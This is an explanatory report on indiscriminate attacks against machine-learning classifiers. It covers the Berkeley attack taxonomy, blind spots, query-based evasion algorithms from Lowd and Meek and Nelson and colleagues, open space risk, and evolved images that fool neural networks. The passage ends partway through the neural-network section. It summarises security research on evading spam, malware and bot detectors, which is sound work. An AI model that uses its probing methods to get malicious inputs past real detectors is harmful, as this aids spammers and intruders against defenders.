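# Indiscriminate attacks on classifiers: searching for blind spots instead of cheap evasions

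## What is an indiscriminate attack on a classifier?

In an indiscriminate attack on a classifier, the attacker searches for any malicious input that the classifier accepts by mistake. A classifier is a program that sorts each input into one of a fixed set of classes. A spam filter, for example, either accepts a message as legitimate or rejects it as spam. Malware scanners, network intrusion detectors and the tests that distinguish a website's human visitors from bots are also classifiers, and all of them face people who want malicious inputs accepted. A spammer with a particular message to deliver can change its wording, as little as possible, until the filter accepts it. A spammer who doesn't much care what gets sent can instead mount an indiscriminate attack, looking for any spam that the filter accepts and sending that.

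The filter works on features, which are numbers that describe the message, such as how often each word occurs. Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2013), in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, attacked detectors of malicious PDF files whose features were counts of about 100 keywords in the file's structure, so each file became a point in a space of about 100 dimensions. Like many classifiers, these detectors compute a score g(x) for the point x and compare it with a threshold, here zero. A file that scores below zero counts as legitimate, and any other file counts as malicious. The accepted region is the set of all points that the classifier labels legitimate, here {x : g(x) < 0}, and its border is the decision boundary. The region need not be in one piece, and Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2006), in *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?*, assumed that it consists of several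 separate patches.

The classifier labels every point in the space, including points that match no file anyone has made, so the region it accepts differs from the set of legitimate inputs. It makes errors where the two differ. A false negative is a malicious input inside the accepted region, and a false positive is a legitimate input outside it.

An outside attacker typically sees neither the score nor the boundary. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology, NIST (2025), calls an attack black-box when the attacker has little or no knowledge of the system, though they may be able to submit inputs and receive predictions. Sethi and Kantardzic (2017), in *Data Driven Exploratory Attacks on Black Box Classifiers in Adversarial Domains*, work with a strict version. Their attacker knows which features the classifier uses, has the same access as ordinary visitors, and learns only whether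 the system accepted or rejected each input. An input sent to find this out is called a probe. Sethi and Kantardzic give the example of a bot test that uses two features, mouse speed and the time taken to click, and separates people from bots with a straight line. An attacker who guesses that click time matters can send probes across the range of human reaction times and note which ones pass. Barreno and colleagues had already pointed out that even a reply of "Request denied" lets an attacker map the accepted region this way.

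### The Berkeley taxonomy

This sense of "indiscriminate" comes from a three-axis taxonomy of attacks that Barreno and colleagues drew up at the University of California, Berkeley. Huang, Joseph and colleagues (2011) later extended it in *Adversarial Machine Learning*.

The first is influence. A causative attack, now better known as poisoning, alters the classifier's training data. In an exploratory attack, the attacker doesn't interfere with training, but sends inputs to the trained classifier and, where possible, observes what happens to them.

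The security violation is the damage the attacker wants to do. In an integrity attack, the classifier lets malicious inputs through as false negatives. In an availability attack, the classifier makes so many errors, both false positives and false negatives, that it becomes unusable. Huang and colleagues added a privacy violation, in which the attacker extracts confidential information from the classifier.

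The remaining axis, specificity, matters most here. A targeted attack focuses on one input or a small set of inputs. An indiscriminate attacker has a more flexible goal, which Huang and colleagues describe as "any false negative", repeating the 2006 wording.

Barreno and colleagues also put the combinations into a table. For integrity attacks, its cells describe the attacker's aim like this:

| | Targeted | Indiscriminate |
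|---|---|---|
| Causative | Permit a specific intrusion | Permit at least one intrusion |
| Exploratory | Find a permitted intrusion from a small set of possibilities | Find a permitted intrusion |

Someone who poisons the training data makes a hole in the classifier, while an exploratory attacker has to find one that already exists. The two exploratory cells differ only in the phrase "from a small set of possibilities". Without that restriction, a targeted attack becomes an indiscriminate one, with the same classifier and the same probes. Barreno and colleagues reserve the word "intrusion" for something that harms the computer system behind the detector, so an accepted input that does no harm is not a success for the attacker, however strange it looks.

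Both papers call specificity a continuous spectrum, and Huang and colleagues remark that this holds for specificity more than for the other axes. There is no natural point at which attacks stop being targeted and become indiscriminate. A spammer might have to deliver one exact text, or might have twenty versions of an advertisement and settle for whichever gets through. The operator of a bot may not care how the mouse moves as long as the website lets the bot in.

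Where an attack falls between targeted and indiscriminate still has practical consequences. Barreno and colleagues argue that a targeted attack is more sensitive to small movements of the decision boundary, because it depends on the label of one point or a few. If the boundary shifts and the filter catches the disguised message, the targeted attack has failed, but an attacker who would take any accepted input can try others. They make this argument in a discussion of defences that they call speculative, and they ran no experiment to test it. The geometric reasoning is hard to dispute, though how much it helps the indiscriminate attacker depends on how much of the accepted region a shift removes.

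This report covers one category in the taxonomy, attacks that target a classifier in use and aim for false negatives, with no particular input to disguise. Sethi and Kantardzic study this category under the label "Indiscriminate-Exploratory-Integrity". They contrast it with attacks that start from chosen malicious samples, modify them as little as possible, and give up if the result would be too far from the original. Researchers often treat this distance as the attacker's cost. Sethi and Kantardzic found only one earlier mention of attacks without this restriction, by Zhou and colleagues in 2012, who called them free-range attacks because the adversary can move freely in the data space.

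Even within this literature, people use "indiscriminate" slightly differently. Biggio, Fumera and Roli (2014), in *Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack*, suggest that the goal of an indiscriminate integrity attack may be to maximise the fraction of malicious samples that the classifier gets wrong. That fraction is measured over a set of malicious samples, so a spammer who rewrites each of ten thousand messages would do very well on it, despite having a particular input to disguise each time. By contrast, an attacker who has found one acceptable kind of message and abandoned the other 9,999 has achieved "any false negative" but barely changed the fraction. *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* supports the looser reading used here, in which one permitted intrusion is enough.

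*Wild Patterns* (2017), a survey of the field's first ten years, also includes the victim in its definition of an indiscriminate attack, which aims to get any sample misclassified so as to affect any user or protected service. NIST does not include specificity among its four main dimensions, which are the stage of learning and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. It describes evasion, its term for getting a deployed model to misclassify, as modifying a sample into something similar to the original. That description poorly fits an attack that has no original sample.

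### "Untargeted" and "indiscriminate" elsewhere

Most readers who come to this topic from deep learning will know the word "untargeted", but it means something different from "indiscriminate". In an untargeted attack, the attacker starts from a given input and accepts any wrong answer.

The usual set-up comes from Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They take an image x that a network classifies correctly, choose a wrong label l, and look for the smallest change r that makes the network assign l to x + r. This is now called a targeted attack, because the attacker picks the label. *A Tutorial on Adversarial Learning Attacks and Countermeasures* (2022) defines a non-targeted attack as one in which any class other than the original will do. For example, a non-targeted attack on a photograph of a dog succeeds when the network classifies that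 photograph as anything except a dog. Both kinds of attack start from a given image, whereas an attacker who is indiscriminate in the Berkeley sense does not.

A spam filter has only two classes, so a malicious message can receive only one wrong label, and the deep-learning distinction between targeted and untargeted attacks doesn't apply. Attacks on the filter can still differ in whether the attacker insists on a particular message.

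The literature has separate names for these two choices. *Towards Poisoning of Deep Learning Algorithms with Back-gradient Optimization* (2017) introduced "error specificity" for the choice of label. An error is specific if the attacker wants one particular wrong class and generic if any wrong class will do. "Attack specificity", which ranges from targeted to indiscriminate, still describes the choice of samples. *Wild Patterns* uses the same two terms and notes in a footnote that earlier work had used "targeted" and "indiscriminate" for the choice of label, which can cause confusion. A later survey of poisoning, *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (2022), classifies attacks by both properties. Many papers still use "targeted" without saying which of the two they mean.

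In poisoning, "indiscriminate" has another common meaning, which is that the attack damages a classifier's accuracy across the board. Huang and colleagues describe their own attack of this kind on SpamBayes, a spam filter that scores each word by how often it has appeared in spam and in legitimate mail. The attacker sends emails containing a whole dictionary. Once the filter trains on them as spam, the score of every word in the dictionary rises, and the filter starts sending ordinary legitimate mail to the spam folder. One version used 90,000 words from Usenet, an old network of discussion groups, against a filter trained on 10,000 messages. Huang and colleagues call this attack indiscriminate and contrast it with a targeted one, the focused attack, in which the attacker guesses some of the words in one expected email and poisons only those.

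The dictionary attack manipulates a filter's training data to cause false positives, so that the filter blocks good mail until the user gives up and switches it off. The attack discussed here instead searches for any false negative. It leaves training alone, and ordinary users may notice nothing because the filter treats their own mail as before.

### Blind spots

An exploratory attacker who is not trying to disguise anything in particular searches for what are usually called blind spots. Several groups use this term, but their meanings only partly overlap.

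Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues (2010) use the term "blind spot" most broadly, in *Near-Optimal Evasion of Convex-Inducing Classifiers*. They define blind spots as classes of malicious activity that a detector fails to detect, and they say all known detection techniques have some. This definition depends only on whether the detector misses the activity. If a spammer pads a message with words typical of office correspondence until the filter accepts it, the padded message is in a blind spot, even though it now resembles thousands of genuine office emails.

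In their paper on evasion, Biggio and colleagues use "blind spots" in a narrower sense, to mean regions with low p(x) that the classifier labels legitimate. Here p(x) is the probability density of the data, roughly how common inputs like x are. A region with little training data is not necessarily a blind spot, because the classifier's score there can fall on either side of the threshold. Biggio and colleagues warn that an attack that enters such a region may or may not succeed.

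One demonstration used a simple linear classifier trained on 100 images of handwritten digits, with 3 as the malicious class and 7 as the legitimate one. The attack altered a 3 step by step to lower its score. The classifier soon reliably labelled the image a 7, although it only weakly resembled one and ordinary sevens hardly ever look like that. When the attack also rewarded closeness to known legitimate examples, the result looked like a blend of the two digits. The classifier can accept both images, but only the first, which is unlike real sevens, is a natural example of a blind spot in the narrow sense.

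In deep learning, "blind spot" has come to suggest an error very close to an input that the network classifies correctly, which is how Szegedy and colleagues use it. In one experiment they altered digits by an average of about 0.06 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1, and a linear classifier got every altered digit wrong. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1 left the digits hardly readable, yet the accuracy was still 51 per cent. They describe blind spots as small pockets that random sampling around an image would rarely hit. This meaning depends on having a correctly classified image to start from.

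Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *The Limitations of Adversarial Training and the Blind-Spot Attack*, use "blind spot" in a way that is close to the narrow sense but differs from it. Their blind spots are also regions with little training data, but the inputs there are valid ones that people recognise and the network labels correctly, such as a digit with slightly changed contrast. A small further change to such an input produces an error, even in a network trained to resist small changes. They estimate that about half the test images in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, lie in blind spots of this kind. A spammer searching for false negatives could not use such an input without making that further change, because the classifier still labels it correctly.

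This report uses "blind spot" as Biggio and colleagues did, to mean a part of the accepted region where legitimate data are rare or absent. The definition sets no figure for "rare", so in practice whether a region counts depends on how one measures density, which is difficult with hundreds of features. The definition also doesn't mention an attacker or a starting input. A targeted attack can end up in a blind spot, as the altered 3 probably did, and an indiscriminate attack can succeed outside one with a malicious input that closely resembles ordinary legitimate traffic.

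## How does it differ from searching for the cheapest evasion?

An indiscriminate attacker faces a different search problem from an attacker who has one particular input to disguise. *Adversarial Learning* (Lowd and Meek, 2005) was the first paper to pose the second problem mathematically. In it, a filter blocks a spammer's most persuasive email. Each change that might get the email through also makes it less persuasive, so the spammer looks for the most persuasive message that the filter accepts.

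Earlier work by Dalvi and colleagues assumed that the attacker knows the classifier perfectly. Lowd and Meek's attacker has to learn about it through membership queries, or probes, and can probe any point in the feature space. Lowd and Meek admit that this is an idealisation, since it may be hard to construct a real object with a given set of features.

### Minimal adversarial cost

A cost function describes what the attacker wants, by giving every input x a number that is zero or more. Lowd and Meek mostly use a weighted sum of changes,

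cost(x) = a1·|x1 − x1⁰| + a2·|x2 − x2⁰| + … + an·|xn − xn⁰|,

where x⁰ is the input the attacker would most like to send and each weight ai is the price of changing feature i by one unit. Removing the name of the product from an advertisement would probably cost more than removing most other words, so it would have a larger weight. If every weight is 1 and the features record which words are present, the cost is the number of words that the spammer adds or removes.

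The minimal adversarial cost, or MAC, is the lowest cost of any input that the classifier accepts.

Take a classifier with two features, x1 and x2, each between 0 and 1, that accepts an input if x1 + x2 is at most 1.2. The attacker's original, (0.9, 0.8), adds up to 1.7, so the classifier rejects it. The attacker must lower the sum by at least 0.5 to get an input accepted, and if both cost weights are 1, that costs at least 0.5. Lowering x1 to 0.4 or x2 to 0.3 costs exactly 0.5, as does splitting the reduction between them, so the MAC is 0.5.

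Finding the exact minimum may take too many queries, so Lowd and Meek also consider attackers who settle for an accepted input that costs at most k times the MAC. With k = 2, the attacker in the example could use any accepted input that costs up to 1, such as (0.4, 0.4), which costs 0.9. They call a family of classifiers "ACRE k-learnable" (ACRE stands for adversarial classifier reverse engineering) if some algorithm always finds such an input with polynomially many queries. Polynomial means that the number of queries grows no faster than some fixed power of the number of features and of the space needed to write down the classifier and the attacker's starting examples. Trying every combination of yes-or-no features is not polynomial, and with 100 features it would take more than 10^30 queries.

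### The accepted example that the attacker starts with

Lowd and Meek's attacker starts with one example that the classifier rejects and one that it accepts, which they say is not an onerous assumption in most domains. But an indiscriminate attacker is still searching for an accepted input. In discussing cost functions, Lowd and Meek note that if every input has the same cost, their attacker doesn't need to send any queries, because the accepted example it starts with is already optimal.

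The theory assumes that the attacker has an example the classifier accepts, but that example isn't necessarily a false negative, so it may be useless as an indiscriminate attack. In Lowd and Meek's spam experiments, it is a legitimate email, which a spammer can find in any inbox and gains nothing by sending.

Lowd and Meek use the accepted example to locate the decision boundary. Their algorithm starts from the rejected example and changes its features one at a time to match the accepted one. The label must flip at some step, and the inputs just before and just after the flip differ in only one feature. With n features, this takes at most n queries.

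Suppose the features are continuous and the classifier is linear, so it compares a weighted sum of the features with a threshold. The attacker moves to a point very close to the boundary, then measures how far each feature has to change before the label flips. These distances give the classifier's relative weights. The cheapest evasion changes only the feature with the most influence on the classifier per unit of cost. Lowd and Meek prove that this method gets the attacker within a factor of 1 + ε of the minimum cost, for any ε > 0, in polynomially many queries.

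Yes-or-no features are harder. Even deciding whether a given feature can ever change the label is NP-complete, which means that nobody knows an efficient method that always works. If every change counts equally, the attacker can still find an accepted message with at most twice the minimum number of changes. The algorithm starts from the accepted example and works back towards the spammer's ideal message. It undoes a difference between the two, or replaces two differences with a single new one, whenever the filter still accepts the result. Lowd and Meek prove that the factor of 2 holds once neither step is possible.

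They tested a faster version of this algorithm on two linear spam filters, a naive Bayes model and a maximum entropy model, both trained on 500,000 Hotmail messages. The attacker could add or remove words from a list. With a list of 23,000 English words, the median attack on the naive Bayes filter changed 23 words and took about 261,000 queries, while the median attack on the maximum entropy filter changed 10 words and took about 119,000. A list of the 1,000 most common words cut the median number of queries to about 25,000 and 10,000, but the attacks changed a few more words. More than half the attacks changed at most 17 per cent more words than the minimum needed, and none changed over 50 per cent more.

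These figures exclude the runs in which the attacker never found a word that flipped the label (16.3 per cent of runs against naive Bayes and 27.6 per cent against maximum entropy). Lowd and Meek also say they designed the algorithms to be easy to analyse, not to save queries. Even so, a great deal of the probing went into keeping the message close to the original spam. A less demanding spammer could have stopped at the first accepted mixture of the two emails that still advertised something. The experiment didn't measure how many queries that would have taken.

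### Classifiers with one convex class

Nelson and colleagues extended the theory to classifiers for which either the accepted or the rejected region is convex. A region is convex if the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. For a linear classifier, both regions are convex. An anomaly detector that accepts everything inside a ball around normal traffic has a convex accepted region. In the task they call near-optimal evasion, the attacker tries to find an accepted input whose cost is at most 1 + ε times the MAC, using as few queries as possible.

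Suppose that the rejected region is convex and that the cost is a weighted sum of changes, as before. In two dimensions, the inputs that cost a given amount C form a diamond around the original. In D dimensions the corresponding shape has 2D corners, and at each corner only one feature differs from the original. If the classifier rejects all the corners, by convexity it also rejects everything between them, so no accepted input costs less than C. If it accepts a corner, the attacker has found an evasion that costs C. The attacker therefore needs at most 2D probes to learn whether the MAC lies above or below C.

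The attacker can then repeat the test at other costs to narrow the range. Let C⁺ be a cost below which the classifier is known to reject everything, and C⁻ the cost of the cheapest accepted input so far. Each round tests C = √(C⁺ · C⁻) and replaces one of the two bounds. The number of rounds needed is

L = log₂[ log₂(C⁻/C⁺) / log₂(1 + ε) ], rounded up.

In the two-feature example, suppose the attacker knows that the classifier accepts (0.2, 0.2), which costs 1.3, and rejects everything that costs less than 0.1. Raising either feature moves the input away from the boundary, so only the probes that lower x1 or x2 matter. The classifier rejects both at a cost of 0.36, accepts the one that lowers x1 at 0.68, rejects both at 0.497, and accepts the one that lowers x1 at 0.583. After these four rounds, the attacker has an accepted input, roughly (0.32, 0.8), that costs 17 per cent more than the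 true minimum. The formula also gives four rounds for ε = 0.2.

This search needs at most 2D·L probes. Nelson and colleagues improve on it by searching along one direction for about √L steps before checking the others. Each pass either narrows the range considerably or rules out at least one direction, so the number of probes grows only as L + √L·D. They prove that in the worst case every algorithm needs at least D or L probes, whichever is larger, so no algorithm can do much better.

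If the accepted region is the convex one, testing the corners isn't enough, because the region may touch the diamond somewhere between them. The attacker instead takes a random walk through the accepted region, starting from the accepted example, and averages the points visited to estimate the centre. The attacker then cuts the region through this centre, discards the large part on the side away from the original, and repeats the process in what remains. This succeeds with high probability but takes on the order of D^5 probes, ignoring logarithmic factors, and D^5 is ten billion with 100 features.

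None of these methods reconstructs the whole boundary, which for convex regions in general would take a number of queries exponential in the number of features. *Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers*, a longer paper by the same group (Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2010; journal version 2012), explains why the attacker doesn't need to. After any series of answers, many classifiers remain consistent with what the attacker has seen. An attacker who wants to reverse engineer the classifier tries to make these candidates agree nearly everywhere. For near-optimal evasion, the attacker needs only one input that would be a cheap evasion against all of them, even if they disagree elsewhere. An indiscriminate attacker can leave even more of the boundary unknown, because any useful input that the classifier accepts will do.

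The longer paper also shows how much depends on how one measures cost. If the rejected region is convex and the cost is ordinary straight-line distance, every algorithm needs at least

[ (1 + ε)² / ((1 + ε)² − 1) ]^((D − 2)/2)

queries in the worst case. With 100 features, that comes to about 1.3 million queries to get within a factor of 2 of the minimum, and about 10^37 to get within 10 per cent. This looks like strong protection, but the attacker in the theorem already has an accepted input before sending the first query. All of the difficulty lies in finding a cheap one.

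### Starting without an accepted example

Some of this theory does apply to an attacker who has no accepted example. If the rejected region is convex, Nelson and colleagues suggest testing the corners of larger and larger diamonds until the classifier accepts one. The diamonds grow so quickly that few rounds are needed. Even if the MAC is a million times the starting cost, five rounds are enough, which means at most 1,000 probes with 100 features. An indiscriminate attacker could use the same procedure and stop at the first accepted corner, if an input that far from the original is still useful.

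A convex accepted region is harder to attack. The random walk needs an accepted point to start from, and the corners of larger and larger diamonds could all miss a small accepted ball. Lowd and Meek give a more extreme example, a short logical formula over n yes-or-no features that accepts just two of the 2^n possible inputs. They show that an attacker who has one of the two may find the other only by a lucky guess or an exponentially long search. An attacker who starts with neither faces nearly the same difficulty. An indiscriminate attack can therefore be hard even though any accepted input will do, because the accepted region may be tiny.

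Nelson and colleagues come closest to the indiscriminate problem when they consider features that the attacker doesn't care about, which have a weight of zero. Changing these features adds nothing to the attacker's cost, so the attacker would like to evade the classifier by changing only them. In the worst case, such an accepted input could be arbitrarily far away in any direction, and they call the search for it intractable. They suggest giving these features a small weight, running the usual search, and repeating it with smaller and smaller weights. This may find a suitable input, but they offer no guarantee. If all the weights are zero, every accepted input has the same cost, so the attacker has no preferred message.

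### A limit on distance

The attackers so far want the lowest cost. In their paper on evasion, Biggio and colleagues instead fix the highest cost that the attacker will bear and look for the best attack within that limit. Their attacker solves

minimise g(x) subject to d(x, x⁰) ≤ d_max,

where g is the classifier's score, or the attacker's estimate of it, d is a distance suited to the application, and x⁰ is again the original malicious input. A lower score means that the classifier treats the input more confidently as legitimate. Biggio and colleagues point out that an input only just across the boundary would be enough for an evasion, but the defender could easily stop it by adjusting the threshold a little. A sensible attacker goes as far into the accepted region as the limit allows.

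To find such an input, their algorithm moves x in small steps in the direction that lowers the score fastest. If a step goes beyond d_max, the algorithm moves x back to the edge of the permitted area. For a spammer, d_max could be the number of words they can change before the message loses its meaning. In their experiments, Biggio and colleagues raise d_max to simulate attackers with more freedom to change their inputs.

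Suppose the attacker in the two-feature example has a limit of 0.3. The attacker can lower the sum only to 1.4, which is above the threshold of 1.2, so the attack fails and the attacker gives up. Yet the classifier accepts 68 per cent of the square, including (0.5, 0.5) and every point below and to the left of it. With a limit of 0.6, the attacker could lower the sum to 1.1, which the classifier would accept.

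### Free-range and restrained attacks

*Adversarial Support Vector Machine Learning* (Zhou, Kantarcioglu and colleagues, 2012) describes two attack models, one with a strict limit of this sort and one in which the limit can disappear, and uses them to train classifiers that anticipate attacks. In both models, the attacker adds a displacement δ_i to an existing malicious point x_i, while legitimate points stay where they are.

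In the free-range attack, the attacker only needs to know the valid range of each feature. If feature j can take values from x_j^min to x_j^max, the displacement has to satisfy

C_f·(x_j^min − x_ij) ≤ δ_ij ≤ C_f·(x_j^max − x_ij).

The number C_f lies between 0 and 1 and controls how aggressive the attack is. At C_f = 0, no feature can change. At C_f = 0.5, each feature can move up to halfway from its current value to either end of its range, and at C_f = 1 it can take any valid value. In the two-feature example, the lowest sum the attacker can reach is 1.7·(1 − C_f), so the classifier starts to accept attacks once C_f reaches about 0.3.

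The restrained attack adds a destination. For each malicious point, the attacker picks a target x_i^t that looks legitimate, such as the estimated centre of the legitimate data or a real legitimate example, and moves towards it. The displacement must satisfy

0 ≤ (x_ij^t − x_ij)·δ_ij ≤ C_ξ·(1 − C_δ·|x_ij^t − x_ij| / (|x_ij| + |x_ij^t|))·(x_ij^t − x_ij)².

The left-hand inequality allows movement only toward the target. The right-hand one limits the share of the distance that the point can cover, and this share is smaller for a feature whose value is far from the target's. Both constants lie between 0 and 1. A larger C_δ restrains the attack more, and a larger C_ξ lets it go further. Movement is limited because a malicious input tends to become less useful to the attacker the further it moves from its starting point. For example, a thief with a stolen credit card can imitate a normal purchase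 by spending less, but then makes less money.

Suppose the target in the two-feature example is (0.3, 0.2) and both constants are 1. Then x1 can move half the distance to its target and x2 can move 40 per cent. The attacker can therefore reach (0.6, 0.56), which the classifier accepts. If C_ξ is 0.5 instead, the attacker can get no further than (0.75, 0.68), which the classifier rejects.

Sethi and Kantardzic cite the free-range attack as a forerunner of their own, but the two are only partly alike. The free-range attack moves existing malicious points, and for any C_f below 1, each point's starting position limits where it can end. At C_f = 1 the starting position no longer matters, because every point can reach the whole valid range. Even then, the model has no separate test of whether the moved point would still be useful to the attacker. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that a malicious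 point can lose much of its value if it moves too far, so they regard the restrained model as more realistic.

### The two problems side by side

Let A be the accepted region and U the useful set, the inputs that would serve the attacker's purpose if the classifier accepted them. Both kinds of attacker can send at most q probes.

- **Targeted attack:** given an original x⁰ and a limit B, find an x in A with cost(x) ≤ B. An attacker after the cheapest evasion looks for the x in A with the lowest cost.
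- **Indiscriminate attack:** find any x in both A and U.

The indiscriminate problem has no x⁰ and no cost function. It needs only a yes-or-no judgement of whether an input is useful, though that judgement may be hard to make in practice.

A successful targeted attack also solves the indiscriminate problem if every input within the limit B belongs to U. This should hold, because B is meant to mark the point beyond which changes ruin the input. The input that the targeted attacker found is then both accepted and useful, so an indiscriminate attacker can send it unchanged. But if the cost is a poor measure of usefulness, some inputs within B may be useless. Deleting the web link from a spam email, for example, is a small edit that leaves the spammer with nothing to gain. Nelson and colleagues therefore suggest giving such features a larger weight.

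The reverse doesn't hold. If a classifier withstands every targeted attack with limit B, then A contains no input that costs B or less, but it may contain inputs that cost more. The attacker with a limit of 0.3 fails against the two-feature classifier, but a second attacker, who runs a bot and can use any point in the square, can choose any input the classifier accepts. For a third attacker, only inputs whose features add up to at least 1.3 are useful. The classifier accepts none of those, so an indiscriminate attack is impossible. The result of the targeted test is the same whether the classifier faces the second attacker or the third, so an evaluator who knew only that result couldn't tell which of them would succeed.

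This difference also affects what can be concluded from the number of probes an attacker needs. In *Classifier Evasion*, Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues describe near-optimal evasion as a model of someone who wants to launch "a specific attack". They argue that a classifier that takes such an attacker many probes to evade has significant evidence of being secure. That is reasonable for a spammer with one message to deliver, but it can be misleading for an indiscriminate attacker. Nelson and colleagues suspect that near-optimal evasion is impossible in general when the accepted region consists of separate pieces, because a small piece could lie right next to the attacker's original input and never be found. An indiscriminate attacker doesn't need that piece and can use any other that contains a useful input.

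## Why do classifiers accept inputs unlike any they were trained on?

A classifier has to label every possible input, but its training data cover only a small part of the input space. Everywhere else, it applies whatever rule happened to separate the training examples.

The two-feature classifier from earlier accepts an input if x1 + x2 is at most 1.2. If the legitimate training data fill the square where both features lie between 0 and 0.3, and the malicious data fill the square where both lie between 0.7 and 1, the classifier makes no training errors, because the legitimate features add up to at most 0.6 and the malicious ones to at least 1.4. But it accepts 68 per cent of the unit square, and the legitimate data fill only 9 per cent. In the other 59 per cent, it accepts inputs unlike any legitimate example. One such input is (0.95, 0.05), which has a first feature typical of malicious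 data and a second typical of legitimate data, and no training example shows how to label it.

The training data don't determine the threshold of 1.2 either. Any threshold from 0.6 to just under 1.4 gives no training errors, and raising it across that range increases the accepted share of the square from 18 to 82 per cent.

Training typically minimises an average loss over the n examples,

(1/n)·[L(y1, f(x1)) + … + L(yn, f(xn))],

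where L measures how wrong the prediction f(xi) is for an example whose true label is yi. The label of a point far from all the examples doesn't appear in this sum. Biggio and colleagues explain the problem in terms of probability. Many classifiers' scores amount to an estimate of how likely an input is to be malicious, given that it has turned up. The score contains no information about p(x), how common such inputs are in the first place. Where p(x) is close to zero, mistakes add almost nothing to the expected error, so training hardly constrains the score there. A small training set makes this worse.

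More features leave more room for blind spots. If each of ten features runs from 0 to 1 and the legitimate data fill only the range from 0 to 0.3 on each, the data occupy about six millionths of the space. A linear rule halfway between the two classes still accepts half the space. If a feature is zero in every training example, its weight in a linear classifier also has no effect on the training error. When that weight is zero, an attacker can give the feature any value without changing the classifier's output.

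### Open space risk

Scheirer, Rocha and colleagues (2013), in *Toward Open Set Recognition*, proposed a way to measure this excess. They worked on image recognition in which a system meets kinds of object that were absent from its training data. They call the space far from known data "open space", and define the open space risk of a classifier as

R = (volume of open space that the classifier accepts) / (total volume that it accepts).

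To keep the volumes finite, they measure only the space inside a large ball around the data. If the unit square replaces the ball and everything outside the legitimate data counts as open space, the two-feature classifier has a risk of 0.59/0.68, or about 87 per cent. A classifier that accepted only the small legitimate square would have a risk of zero.

A linear classifier accepts a half-space, meaning everything on one side of a flat boundary, however far away. If the training data fit in a ball of radius r and the outer ball has radius R₀, the risk is roughly 1 − (r/R₀)^d in d dimensions. When the outer ball is twice as wide as the inner one, the risk is roughly 75 per cent in two dimensions and 99.9 per cent in ten, and it approaches 100 per cent as the outer ball grows. Scheirer and colleagues give the example of a linear classifier trained to tell dogs from birds and frogs, which may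 label a raccoon a dog because nothing limits how far the "dog" side extends.

Scheirer and colleagues ran experiments with support vector machines (SVMs), which place the boundary as far as possible from the nearest examples of each class. In one set, they trained an SVM to recognise one class using 70 photographs of it and 14 from each of five other classes. They then tested it on 30 new photographs of that class and 435 photographs from 87 other classes, most of which were absent from its training data. They repeated this for 88 classes. When they reduced the number of other classes in training from 30 to 3, every two-class method they compared performed worse.

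They also added a second boundary parallel to the first, so that the classifier accepted only the slab between them. This significantly improved on ordinary linear SVMs in all but one comparison, which suggests that some of the errors came from accepting an unlimited half-space. The unfamiliar inputs in these tests were ordinary photographs of other objects, though, and nobody was searching for images that the classifier would accept.

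Open space risk is also a limited measure of security because it weights all open space equally. Scheirer and colleagues justify the equal weighting by the lack of any reason to prefer one label there, and they present the formula as one of several possibilities. But an attacker doesn't choose points in proportion to volume, so a small accepted region can matter more than a large one if it is easier to find or contains more useful inputs.

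### Which class receives the empty space

The empty space doesn't always go to the legitimate class. That depends on the type of model and on where the training examples lie.

A linear classifier assigns every point in the input space to one of two classes, and its boundary can be unstable far from the training data. Scheirer and colleagues point out that one additional training example can tilt the boundary. A slight tilt barely moves the boundary near the existing examples, but moves it a long way in distant regions.

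A nearest-neighbour classifier gives each input the label of the closest training example, however far away that example is. In the two-feature example, the dividing line is x1 + x2 = 1, so the classifier accepts half the square. If the defender then adds one malicious example at (1, 0), the classifier starts rejecting inputs around that corner, but its decisions around the opposite corner don't change.

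A decision tree splits the data on one feature at a time. Here a single split, such as accepting everything with x1 ≤ 0.5, separates the classes, so the tree never uses x2. It accepts (0.4, 0.9), which the original linear rule rejects, and rejects (0.9, 0.1), which the linear rule accepts. Two classifiers with perfect scores on the same data can have different blind spots.

Kernel methods add up the influence of individual training examples. Biggio and colleagues write the score of an SVM as

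g(x) = α1·y1·k(x, x1) + … + αn·yn·k(x, xn) + b,

where yi is +1 for malicious examples and −1 for legitimate ones, the αi are weights, and b is a constant. A common choice of k is the radial basis function, or RBF, exp(−γ·‖x − xi‖²), which shrinks towards zero as x moves away from xi. Far from all the examples, only b is left. If b is negative, the classifier accepts all of the distant space, and if b is positive, it rejects all of it.

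Suppose a model of this kind uses one legitimate example at (0.15, 0.15) and one malicious example at (0.85, 0.85), each with a weight of 1, and γ = 20. It accepts about 79 per cent of the square with b = −0.1 and about 21 per cent with b = 0.1. All the rules below classify both small squares of training data correctly.

| Rule | Share of the square accepted | Accepted without legitimate data | Open space risk |
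|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, x1 + x2 ≤ 1.2 | 68% | 59% | 87% |
| Nearest neighbour | 50% | 41% | 82% |
| Tree, x1 ≤ 0.5 | 50% | 41% | 82% |
| RBF kernel, b = −0.1 | 79% | 70% | 89% |
| RBF kernel, b = 0.1 | 21% | 12% | 57% |
| Accept only the legitimate square | 9% | 0% | 0% |

Biggio and colleagues plot two possible outcomes for a curved boundary. In one, the boundary encloses the malicious class, so an attacker can move away from known attacks in almost any direction and be accepted. In the other, it encloses the legitimate class, and an attacker who moves into a region without data can get stuck there, still rejected. Because that attacker has to find the legitimate data, Biggio and colleagues added a reward for resembling legitimate examples to their attack. Some training methods deliberately enclose the legitimate class, but an ordinary two-class method may produce either outcome.

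### Images that fool neural networks

*Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2014) is the best-known demonstration of these errors in deep learning. The three researchers searched for images that a network would label with high confidence, without starting from a photograph. Their main targets were AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012 trained on 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 classes, and LeNet, a smaller network for handwritten digits.

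The search imitated evolution. It kept the best image for each class, picked one at random, altered it, and submitted the result to the network. If the new image scored higher for any class than that class's current best, it replaced that image. One version started from random noise and could change each pixel independently. The other built images from mathematical functions of pixel position, which tend to produce symmetrical or repeating patterns.

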